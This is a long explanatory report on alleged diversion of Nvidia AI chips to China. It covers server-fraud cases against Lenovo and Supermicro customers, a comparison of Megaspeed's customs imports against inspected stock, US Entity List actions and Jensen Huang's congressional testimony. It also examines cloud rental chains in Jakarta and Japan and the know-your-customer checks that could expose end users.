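Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that falsified its identity and paperwork. Hsu's plea supports the claim of deception, and nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. But Hao Global had been dormant since 2014, and its business addresses included vacant office suites. A US attorney described it as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025).

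Lenovo could have seen some of these signs more easily than others. The Chinese source of the money was hard to spot because the funds passed through other companies before Hao Global paid. But a visit to the offices or a request for accounts would have been enough to raise doubts about a $160 million customer. The description of a domestic sale also fits the first order better than the second, for which Hsu had named a user in Thailand. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the question was whether Lenovo should have done better checks. The warning signs justified a visit before the first shipment, though they do not show that Lenovo knew the truth.

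Supermicro's defence is more complicated because the alleged deceivers included one of its directors. *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) called the company a victim of schemes that had deceived federal authorities and its own compliance team. The team stopped shipments and ordered audits, which suggests it noticed something was wrong. But if the allegations are true, people with an interest in the sales overcame its objections.

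Company-1 was also too large to be a routine account. It brought in 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). By December 2025 it claimed to have servers in storage, although a company that really needed computing power would normally install them quickly, because boxed servers earn nothing and lose value as newer chips arrive. Fortune (2026) reports that Supermicro had been in trouble over export controls before, which gave it a reason to protect compliance decisions from sales pressure.

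In August 2026, after an internal investigation, Supermicro announced disciplinary measures that included dismissals in its sales, technical support and business development departments, according to Fortune (2026). It also said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. The dismissals suggest that the failures went beyond the three defendants, though an employee can break company policy without knowing about any smuggling. US law can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit on the job and partly for its benefit, so Supermicro could still be liable even if insiders deceived it. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

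Supermicro is one of the alleged victims in Singapore. The Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November 2026 that the company had provided only limited cooperation, while Supermicro says it has been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Its help matters because the fraud charges depend on what Aperia told suppliers such as Supermicro.

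## Megaspeed: chips imported against chips inspected

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and investigators want to know whether some of them went on to China. In the Supermicro and Hao Global cases, prosecutors can point to particular false statements about who would use the servers, but no authority has yet shown that Megaspeed made such a statement. Much of the public evidence about Megaspeed is that customs records list far more chips than Nvidia's staff reported seeing in its data centres.

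US officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but nobody has published a complete count of its chips. The company keeps servers in data centres and rents out their computing power, so an inspector should be able to find what it imported. The chips should also suit item accounting, a method of counting numbered objects that works well for sealed uranium cylinders.

### From a games company to Nvidia's largest buyer in the region

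Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry describes Alice Huang as a former chief executive, chairperson and key controller of the company. She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

Megaspeed's new Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from the US branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions for supplying the Chinese military, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a New York Times investigation reproduced by World Trade Scanner. Nvidia therefore knew about many of Megaspeed's purchases only through the companies that sold the servers.

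The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported by Mint. Singapore's police and customs began their own inquiry in February 2025, apparently without knowing about the American one.

Megaspeed made most of its Nvidia purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A US permit system for chips going to South-East Asia was due to start around then, but the Trump administration scrapped it.

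That month, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On 24 June 2025, BIS carried out an end-use check at the company with Alice Huang present. Singapore first learned of the American interest through this check, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). Police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport. Also in June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Public accounts of the BIS check mention a visit and an interview but don't give a number of chips.

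### The chip ledger

Bloomberg made its own comparison of chips imported and chips inspected in December 2025, taking the import figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that the data company Big Trade Data had compiled. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch and November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, a recent generation that President Trump had said he would not approve for export to China. But Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that US officials received.

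Nvidia also inspected separate warehouses. One of its officials told Bloomberg that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number not yet installed.

The ledger below shows how much of a material balance an outsider can draw up for Megaspeed.

| Entry | All Nvidia chips | Blackwell chips | Who should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, 2023 | Probably none | None | Megaspeed |
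| Imports to November 2025 | At least 136,000 | More than 68,000 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs |
| Re-exports and resales | Not published | Not published | Megaspeed, customs for re-exports |
| Seen in data centres | Not published | A few thousand | Nvidia |
| Seen in warehouses | Not published | Not published | Nvidia |
| Unaccounted for | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody outside the inquiries |

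Suppose Megaspeed imported 70,000 Blackwells, none left the country, and "a few thousand" means 4,000. The warehouses should then have contained 66,000. Nvidia declined to say how many its staff counted there, which is the figure needed to tell whether any were missing. If they counted 66,000, none were missing, but if they counted 30,000, then 36,000 were missing, worth about $1.2 billion at the average price in the customs records.

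Epoch AI reads Bloomberg's report as insinuating that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. That describes the gap fairly, but it counts only the chips in the data centres. Those in storage need to be subtracted from the gap before estimating how many chips may have been smuggled.

### Innocent reasons for full warehouses

A large stock could have an innocent explanation. A company that expected to need a US permit after 15 May had good reason to buy early, even if it had nowhere to install the servers yet. Data centres also take time to prepare, and Jensen Huang has said that computers with Nvidia chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months.

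The customs figures also include a batch of Blackwells that arrived in November 2025, a month before Bloomberg published, so it would not be surprising if some were not yet running. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list five months before the batch arrived, so that decision evidently did not stop every shipment. A server maker or distributor may have delivered machines it already had.

But most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before the report. Keeping 66,000 chips in boxes would have tied up $2.2 billion, at the average price of about $34,000 each. A legitimate cloud company might accept that for a few weeks, but it would need a good explanation for half a year, such as a delayed building or power connection.

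Megaspeed could also have sold some servers to another company in Malaysia that was allowed to have them. Those chips would be missing from Megaspeed's buildings without having gone to China. The gap justifies a demand for sales records, but it can't show where any particular chip went. Stronger evidence would be an export record, or a serial number from a server in China that matched one of Megaspeed's purchases.

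Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that Megaspeed's chips were "reportedly popping up illegally" in data centres and in a project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her opening statement relied on press reports and gave no serial numbers. If someone has read serial numbers off machines in Shanghai, the warehouse totals matter much less.

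### Customs records and electricity

The import total is probably the most reliable figure in the ledger, because Malaysian and Indonesian customs collected it for their own purposes long before the dispute about Megaspeed became public. Megaspeed's average price per chip also looks right. It is close to the price in the Earthmade smuggling case, where eight-chip servers cost roughly $280,000, or $35,000 per chip.

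But the importer or its agent fills in the customs form, and the total covers only the two countries that Bloomberg examined, not Thailand, where Megaspeed also has a subsidiary. The true number may therefore be higher than 136,000. The import records also don't show whether a server left Malaysia a week later.

Electricity supply is a separate check on how many chips Megaspeed could have been running. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip H100 server, 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts before cooling, and the newer Blackwells need more. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centers ended its contract with Megaspeed at a Malaysian site after the US inquiry began, and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company. That capacity could have powered about 55,000 H100s, or fewer Blackwells.

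Megaspeed used other sites too, so this figure does not show that it lacked the power for the rest of its chips. But each landlord knows how much capacity it promised and how much electricity Megaspeed used. An investigator could add up the landlords' readings without asking Megaspeed or Nvidia. If the total were 20 megawatts, most of the chips could not have been running at those sites. The investigator would still have to find out whether those chips were in storage or had gone to China.

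Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. With both figures, officials could see quickly when a company had imported far more chips than it could run.

### The boxes that stayed closed

Nvidia's product knowledge and records should help it match a server to a sale, but its account of the Megaspeed visits has changed several times. In mid-November 2025 it said the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. On 29 October 2026, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", according to IBTimes UK's *I Counted Every One of Those Chips* (2026).

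Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had tried to inspect the shipments but got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Both accounts could be true if Megaspeed refused access before June 2025 and Nvidia opened the remaining boxes on later visits, but Nvidia has not published a count that would confirm this. Its November 2025 statement is also hard to reconcile with its decision five months earlier to stop selling to Megaspeed. If Nvidia had resolved its doubts by November, it did not explain how.

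An inspection can fail even if the company refuses access to only a small part of its stock. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 crates, and 200 of them contain no chips. If the company decides which 800 crates the inspector may open, all 800 can contain chips. If the inspector instead picks only 20 at random, the chance that all of them contain chips is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so the 20 random crates are much better evidence than the company's 800.

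An inspector also has to know which buildings to visit. Nvidia's description of Megaspeed's data centres to US officials differed from both Megaspeed's public list and what the company had said in private. A 2024 investor presentation in Chinese promoted a large cluster "in a specific area" without naming the place. Bloomberg also reported that a Chinese company with the same branding had advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai, working on restricted Nvidia chips. The advertisements are a reason to look there, but they do not show that any of the 136,000 chips arrived.

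Finally, a visit can only confirm what is there that day. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions other smuggling schemes in which people removed the chips from servers after an inspection. A second visit would have to count the chips as well as the servers, since an empty server can still have the right label on its case.

Nvidia is not a neutral inspector either, because it earns money from the sales and a finding of diversion would embarrass it. Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, which he did not report to the company's board or to the government. He says he gave her no sensitive information. US officials suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. None of this shows that anyone at Nvidia falsified a count, but it is a strong reason for BIS to do its own count.

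It is also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for the checks. Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker* reports that Jensen Huang told members of the House of Representatives that Teter was in charge of export compliance, and that Teter told them the next day that he was not. Representative Gregory Meeks concluded that the company "had no real person in charge". Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was less harsh about Teter, saying he often gave detailed accounts of customers and their ties to the Chinese government.

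### Singapore and Malaysia check the declarations

Singapore's inquiry concerns what companies declared when they bought and exported servers. The machines passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market, and police want to know whether they then went somewhere else. The Home Affairs Ministry said the police could not rely only on declarations made in Singapore and also needed records from the places where the servers came from and where they ended up.

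Those records have been hard to get. Singapore asked the US authorities in July 2025 to help obtain information from Supermicro, which had supplied servers. It repeated the request several times from September onwards and says it has received little. The Straits Times reports that in February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore barred her from returning.

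That decision concerned one person and was made with incomplete foreign records. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

Malaysia could provide the export figures that the ledger lacks. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, rents space in data centres there. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that the trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips and, if so, whether it did so lawfully.

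Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to export or re-export high-performance American chips. Most of Megaspeed's Blackwells had arrived before then, so there may have been several weeks in which a server could leave without a Malaysian permit. US rules would still have applied to the shipment, and the exporter should have filed a customs declaration. But a search of permit applications alone would miss any server that left in those weeks.

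The ministry had also visited the data centres. In November 2026 it said that these visits were part of its regular monitoring and that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. Its December 2025 statement that it saw no clear evidence of violations is easy to mistake for a clearance. A tour can confirm that a data centre exists and contains servers, but it provides little evidence about 136,000 chips unless officials check the machines against a list of serial numbers.

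### Megaspeed's own inventory

Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that on 12 November 2026 the company announced it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and make a full inventory of its chips.

This inventory could be useful even though Megaspeed is paying for it. A chip cannot be in two places, so if the lawyers published every chip's serial number and location, Nvidia could compare the list with its sales and BIS could visit a random sample. A total without serial numbers would be much weaker evidence, because outsiders would have to trust the company's lawyers.

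The count also started late, more than sixteen months after the BIS check, and in the meantime Megaspeed has lost space in at least one data centre. Servers may have moved for ordinary reasons, so the lawyers will need transport records as well as a count. Even a complete inventory in late 2026 would not show where every chip was in the summer of 2025, although it would make large-scale diversion very unlikely.

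### The Entity List decision

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The others include Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata; its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand; and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The US government will generally refuse licence applications to supply any of the seven.

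The filing cites a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. A committee of five government departments decided on the listing. The wording allows the committee to act on a risk of future diversion, so the listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The filing doesn't name the products or the suspected recipients. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said the company had never diverted restricted chips, according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

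The timing of the listing is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. BIS had not added any companies to the list since October 2025. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that the government had held off listing more than 100 other companies to avoid worsening relations with China, so Megaspeed's absence from the list until November was no sign that officials had cleared it. Its addition came after two weeks of public criticism from lawmakers and the Treasury secretary.

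Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that the listing lacks the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology. This could matter because contractors in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. BIS rejects his reading of the listing and says that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

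### Who owns the importer

US investigators want to know both where the chips are and whether Megaspeed is in practice a Chinese company. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, the licence requirement would have applied, and the sales could have broken US rules even if all 136,000 chips were still in Malaysia and Indonesia.

Nvidia told Bloomberg that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. But a September report by C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from public records, describes a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" (the people who ultimately own or profit from the company) that may have ties to China. Even if confirmed, such ties would not by themselves show that Megaspeed has a parent company headquartered there. The finding is still a good reason to demand the full ownership records, which BIS would need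 to apply its rule.

C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Separately, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

These figures show that restricted chips do reach China by such routes. But the report's summary does not connect the 50 shipments to Megaspeed, and their value of $13.4 million is only 0.3% of Megaspeed's imports. At $34,000 each, that is about 400 chips. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. That is likely, since smugglers often disguise their goods. Still, a low count of openly described shipments does not show whether tens of thousands of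 Blackwells left Malaysia under another description.

### A complete count with an unknown user

If inspectors eventually found all 136,000 chips, read every serial number and confirmed that none had left South-East Asia, they would know who had the chips and how much computing time Megaspeed could sell, at most about 3.3 million chip-hours a day. They still would not know who used that time, because a server in Malaysia has the same serial number and location whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou.

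Megaspeed leased Nvidia chips to Alibaba at many of its South-East Asian sites. When Bloomberg reported this in December 2025, US rules still allowed companies to rent chips to Chinese customers for use outside China, according to Thairath Online. The presence of a Chinese user was therefore not evidence that chips had been diverted, and Nvidia could truthfully say such services were permitted.

Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. The largest transactions involving Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary, include a $2.12 billion refundable deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both were part of an agreement to supply computing power.

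The ledger's $13.3 billion cannot replace the $4.6 billion from customs. The documents cover deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as equipment orders, so the same servers may appear more than once, and a contract does not prove delivery. The units also differ. Both entries work out at about $3.4 million per system, twelve times the price of an eight-chip server, so each "system" is probably a whole rack with dozens of chips. Comparing these contracts with the customs total would require knowing how many chips each system contains.

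The documents do not show who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese companies logged in from abroad. They also contain no evidence that any hardware reached China. A deposit from Apex is good evidence that Alibaba wanted the capacity. To find out whether Alibaba used it, an investigator would need to check the servers' login records and bills and ask whether Apex passed any of the capacity on.

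### Jensen Huang's testimony

For years Nvidia had said that it knew of no diversion of its chips, but Jensen Huang gave up that position in December 2026. He told House members on 1 December that some of the company's chips had gone to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer", several sales away from Nvidia.

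Huang did not extend this admission to Megaspeed. He said Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips but was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had done so. When Warren asked about his earlier denials, he replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He would not answer yes or no on whether those denials were true.

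His answers about the no-sell list also limit how far his assurances can be relied on. He had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed sometime in 2024, but he could not recall when he found out that Nvidia had stopped selling to it. He said he had learned the details behind that decision only in the week of the hearing. If so, he did not know about the closed boxes when he told Bloomberg in October that Nvidia had counted every chip.

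In his opening statement, he acknowledged that recent press reports had raised new questions about Megaspeed and promised to cooperate with any official inquiry. He also described new safeguards, including Fleet Intelligence, a technology meant to help detect smuggling, and a board committee on national security and export controls, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.

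By early December 2026, neither the United States nor Singapore had announced charges against Megaspeed. The US Justice Department is leading the criminal investigation. Tim Scott, the Senate committee's chairman, said he would require Nvidia to preserve all its documents on the matter. These should include any reports from Nvidia's warehouse visits, which could supply the most important figure missing from the comparison of chips imported with chips inspected.

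## Clusters rented through a chain of cloud contracts

Counting Megaspeed's chips would not reveal who used them, but journalists have reported who the users were in two other cases. The Wall Street Journal traced a Jakarta cluster, a group of servers that work together, to a Shanghai start-up. The Financial Times reported that Tencent, the Chinese games and social-media group, was the ultimate customer of a Japanese cloud company. Nobody has reported missing chips in either case. The servers stayed outside China, and Chinese companies rented access to them.

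### From Silicon Valley to Jakarta

The Jakarta cluster involved three contracts:

Nvidia → Aivres, US → Indosat, Indonesia → INF Tech, China

Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, sold 32 racks to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, a summary of the Journal's investigation. Each rack contains 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* dates the sale to mid-2024, and the racks were in Jakarta by October 2025. The price of about $3.1 million per rack is close to the price per "system" in Megaspeed's contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary, which supports the guess that those systems were whole racks.

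Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found it a customer, INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. The university reportedly had representatives at the negotiations, but INF signed the contract. Indosat therefore knew who its customer was, as did Aivres, which was only selling the hardware. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received shipments, but that doesn't show whether Nvidia knew about INF.

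All three contracts appear to have been lawful. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres within the United States, Aivres could ship them to Indonesia without a licence, and the export rules still did not cover renting. Selling the racks to INF would have required a licence, even if INF had left them in Jakarta, because a worldwide licence requirement has applied to companies with headquarters in China since November 2023, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

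Zero Hedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, a partisan blog's summary of the Journal's report, cites lawyers who said the arrangement was legal as long as INF did not directly help China with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. INF says it does no military research, but because the export needed no licence, nobody had to prove this to US officials beforehand. The permit system that the Trump administration scrapped in 2025 would have given those officials a chance to examine the customer.

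### Who owns Aivres

Aivres has links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Reports differ on how close the links are. The Wall Street Journal found that Inspur owned one-third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The New York Times described Aivres as Inspur's California business under a new name, with the same offices and staff as before the listing, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*.

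The size of the stake matters legally because, in September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* that BIS then suspended this rule until 10 November 2026. A wholly owned subsidiary would meet the threshold, but a company with a one-third stake held by a listed organisation would not. Neither ownership level made the Jakarta sale unlawful, because Aivres itself was not on the list and the 50% rule did not exist in 2024.

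Indosat's order for the Jakarta racks was less than 2% of Aivres's technology exports to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Those exports totalled at least $5.6 billion, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips, according to Asia Times' account of the New York Times investigation. The New York Times found that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. It took the export figures from trade records, which cover shipments but not remote users, so the finding about customers needs other evidence.

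### Tencent's contracts in Japan

Datasection, a Tokyo company that used to sell marketing services, reached its main customer through a partner, NowNaw Japan. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) announced a contract for a planned data centre in Osaka Prefecture with 625 servers and 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a Blackwell model. The customer would pay $135.3 million a year for three years ($406 million in total), or about $3.09 per chip-hour. Datasection described the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers.

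Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) describes another contract through NowNaw, signed on 3 October 2025. This appears to be the three-year, $800 million agreement for a site in Sydney mentioned in MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), a repost summarising the Financial Times. The two contracts add up to the $1.2 billion in the original report. According to Wccftech's *Tencent Gains Access to Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips*, that report said the contracts covered a significant portion of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwells, and people familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent.

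Datasection has never confirmed this. Its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, told Barron's "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. Tencent said its use of cloud services was transparent and legal, without confirming this particular contract.

The customer probably wasn't using the 5,000 Osaka chips in December 2025. According to MEXC's summary, Tencent was already using thousands of chips near Osaka that month, but Datasection (2026) told investors the following April that servers for its first Japanese project would arrive between May and July, and those for Australia between June and August. In August it announced a further delay to full operations.

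It was using other machines. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026) reveals that the customer had asked for extra capacity early, and that Datasection began providing it in September 2025 with servers belonging to an unnamed overseas company. The contracts ran as follows:

Overseas owner → Inno Japan → Datasection → NowNaw → unnamed customer

NowNaw had set up Inno Japan, and by August 2026 Yuki Azuma represented both companies. Datasection was therefore buying capacity from one company and selling it to another with the same director. Between January and March 2026, the service brought in an average of $33.2 million a month. At the Osaka price, that would pay for about 14,700 chips, though Datasection didn't disclose the number or the model.

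In August 2026, Datasection agreed to leave this arrangement, retroactively from 1 April. NowNaw would pay it $35 million, based on the estimated gross profit for the remaining 18 months. At $33.2 million a month, the contract would have brought in about $598 million over those 18 months, so Datasection seems to have expected a gross margin of roughly 6%. Most of the money would have passed through it to the company supplying the machines. Because the agreement was retroactive, an official checking the contracts in July would have found Datasection in the chain for months that its later accounts leave out, though the agreement would not change the access logs from those months.

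Renting the chips was lawful for the same reason as in Jakarta. Ishihara said that Datasection had obtained approvals from the Commerce Department and Nvidia. But the Osaka contract shows how similar renting can be to buying. Datasection paid $272 million for the 5,000 chips and spreads such costs over five years in its accounts. The contract lasts three years, and Datasection can extend it by two, so one customer could use the chips for all five years.

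### Who could see the user

Neither the news reports nor Datasection's notices describe how users logged in, so the table combines what the companies disclosed with what a seller in each position would normally see. The two companies in each row signed that row's contract, and all the sales appear to have been lawful at the time.

| Seller and buyer | What was sold | Seller knew the user? | Seller saw the user's payments? | Seller saw logins and workload? |
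|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to Aivres | Chips | Unclear | No | No |
| Aivres to Indosat | 32 racks | Yes | No | No |
| Indosat to INF | Computing time | Yes | Yes | Logins, and part of the workload |
| Overseas owner to Inno Japan | Computing time | Unclear | No | Traffic and power use; logins if it ran the accounts |
| Inno Japan to Datasection | Computing time | Probably, through NowNaw | No | Probably not |
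| Datasection to NowNaw | Computing time | Apparently | No, only NowNaw's | Probably not |
| NowNaw to customer | Computing time | Yes | Yes | Logins if it ran the accounts |

A cloud company that provides individual accounts can see who logs in, when and from which network address. If it hands over whole machines, the customer creates the accounts, and the company sees little more than electricity use and network traffic, the contents of which are hidden by encryption. In the Datasection chain, the overseas owner was closest to the hardware but may have known less about the user than NowNaw, which owned none of the machines.

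Datasection planned to run its own sites, so it should have been better placed there. But it had outsourced some of their operation and maintenance to NowNaw and commissioned NowNaw to develop its software for managing large clusters. An investigator checking NowNaw's statements about the customer might therefore find that NowNaw had also made the technical records.

### Five checks on a cloud customer

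In a know-your-customer check, a seller looks into who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. These checks come from banking, and a cloud company can carry them out in five steps.

It first establishes the customer's identity from a company register and the signer's identity documents. For NowNaw, these would show a Tokyo company founded in October 2022 with capital of 10 million yen, about $70,000. That would raise the question of how such a small company could commit to paying $135 million a year.

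The second step is to trace ownership to the ultimate parent, since a Singapore company may belong to a Chinese group. BIS now expects hardware suppliers to keep records of whether a data centre checks for such ownership, direct and indirect, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign.

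Next, the cloud company checks whether the name on the bank account matches the name on the contract. If the customer could not plausibly afford the order, the cloud company also asks where the money comes from. That question would have been worth asking Hao Global, whose deposit came from a company in Hong Kong.

The customer also has to state what it intends to use the chips for. A cloud company can't fully verify this before the work starts, but it can check whether the stated purpose fits the size and length of the order. Training a large model might require 5,000 chips for three years, but running a small accounting firm's website would not. Checking how the chips are later used requires technical records.

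Finally, the cloud company repeats the checks at intervals and after any important change. Reika Omi owned 90% of NowNaw in July 2025, but by August 2026 Azuma owned 90%. Companies can change hands for ordinary reasons, but a provider that checked NowNaw only when signing the three-year contract would have had the wrong owner on file after one year.

### What changes with a reseller

Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller has two customers at first, an Indonesian software company and a Thai university. After four months the reseller adds a third, a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, and rents it 300 of the chips.

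The data centre may do all five checks correctly and still learn nothing about the third company. The reseller is a Singapore company, its owners live there, and it pays from its own account. It truthfully describes its intended use as providing cloud services. Repeating the checks a year later gives the same answers. The data centre might notice new network addresses, but the third company could avoid this by connecting through an office in Singapore.

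Only the reseller has checked the third company, and the reseller would lose a customer if it found a problem. This arrangement doesn't require anyone to lie, unlike the server cases.

A data centre could require the reseller to disclose each customer's name and ultimate parent company, and to report new customers before giving them access. It would also need the right to see contracts and payments so that it could check the reseller's list. If the reseller sold to a second reseller, the second would have to accept the same terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not provide the information operators now need about their customers' customers.

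### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks from companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. Their paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that renting allows more precise controls than selling chips because a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time. The checks would apply only above a threshold that the government could adjust, so most customers would not notice them. Egan and Heim also wanted other countries to adopt similar schemes.

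In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and the people who owned them, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The main concern was hacking, so the rule would not have banned Chinese companies from renting chips.

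The proposal was not yet final when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order from the end of Trump's first term, but the November 2026 rule instead required a licence for the hardware.

The 2024 proposal would probably not have covered either arrangement in this section, even if BIS had adopted it. It applied to American cloud companies and their resellers, while Indosat and Datasection are foreign companies that buy their own servers or rent them from others.

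A narrower version of the idea did become law in January 2026, when BIS began to consider licences for certain chips going to China case by case, on conditions listed in the Federal Register (2026). One condition required the recipient to use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) interprets this as a duty to vet the recipient's customers and end users. For most of 2026, a Chinese company with licensed chips therefore had to check its remote users, while an Indonesian company that had received Blackwells without a licence faced no such condition.

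### The price of looking further

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. After the November rule, Tencent's president said the restrictions would probably slow the development of the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*.

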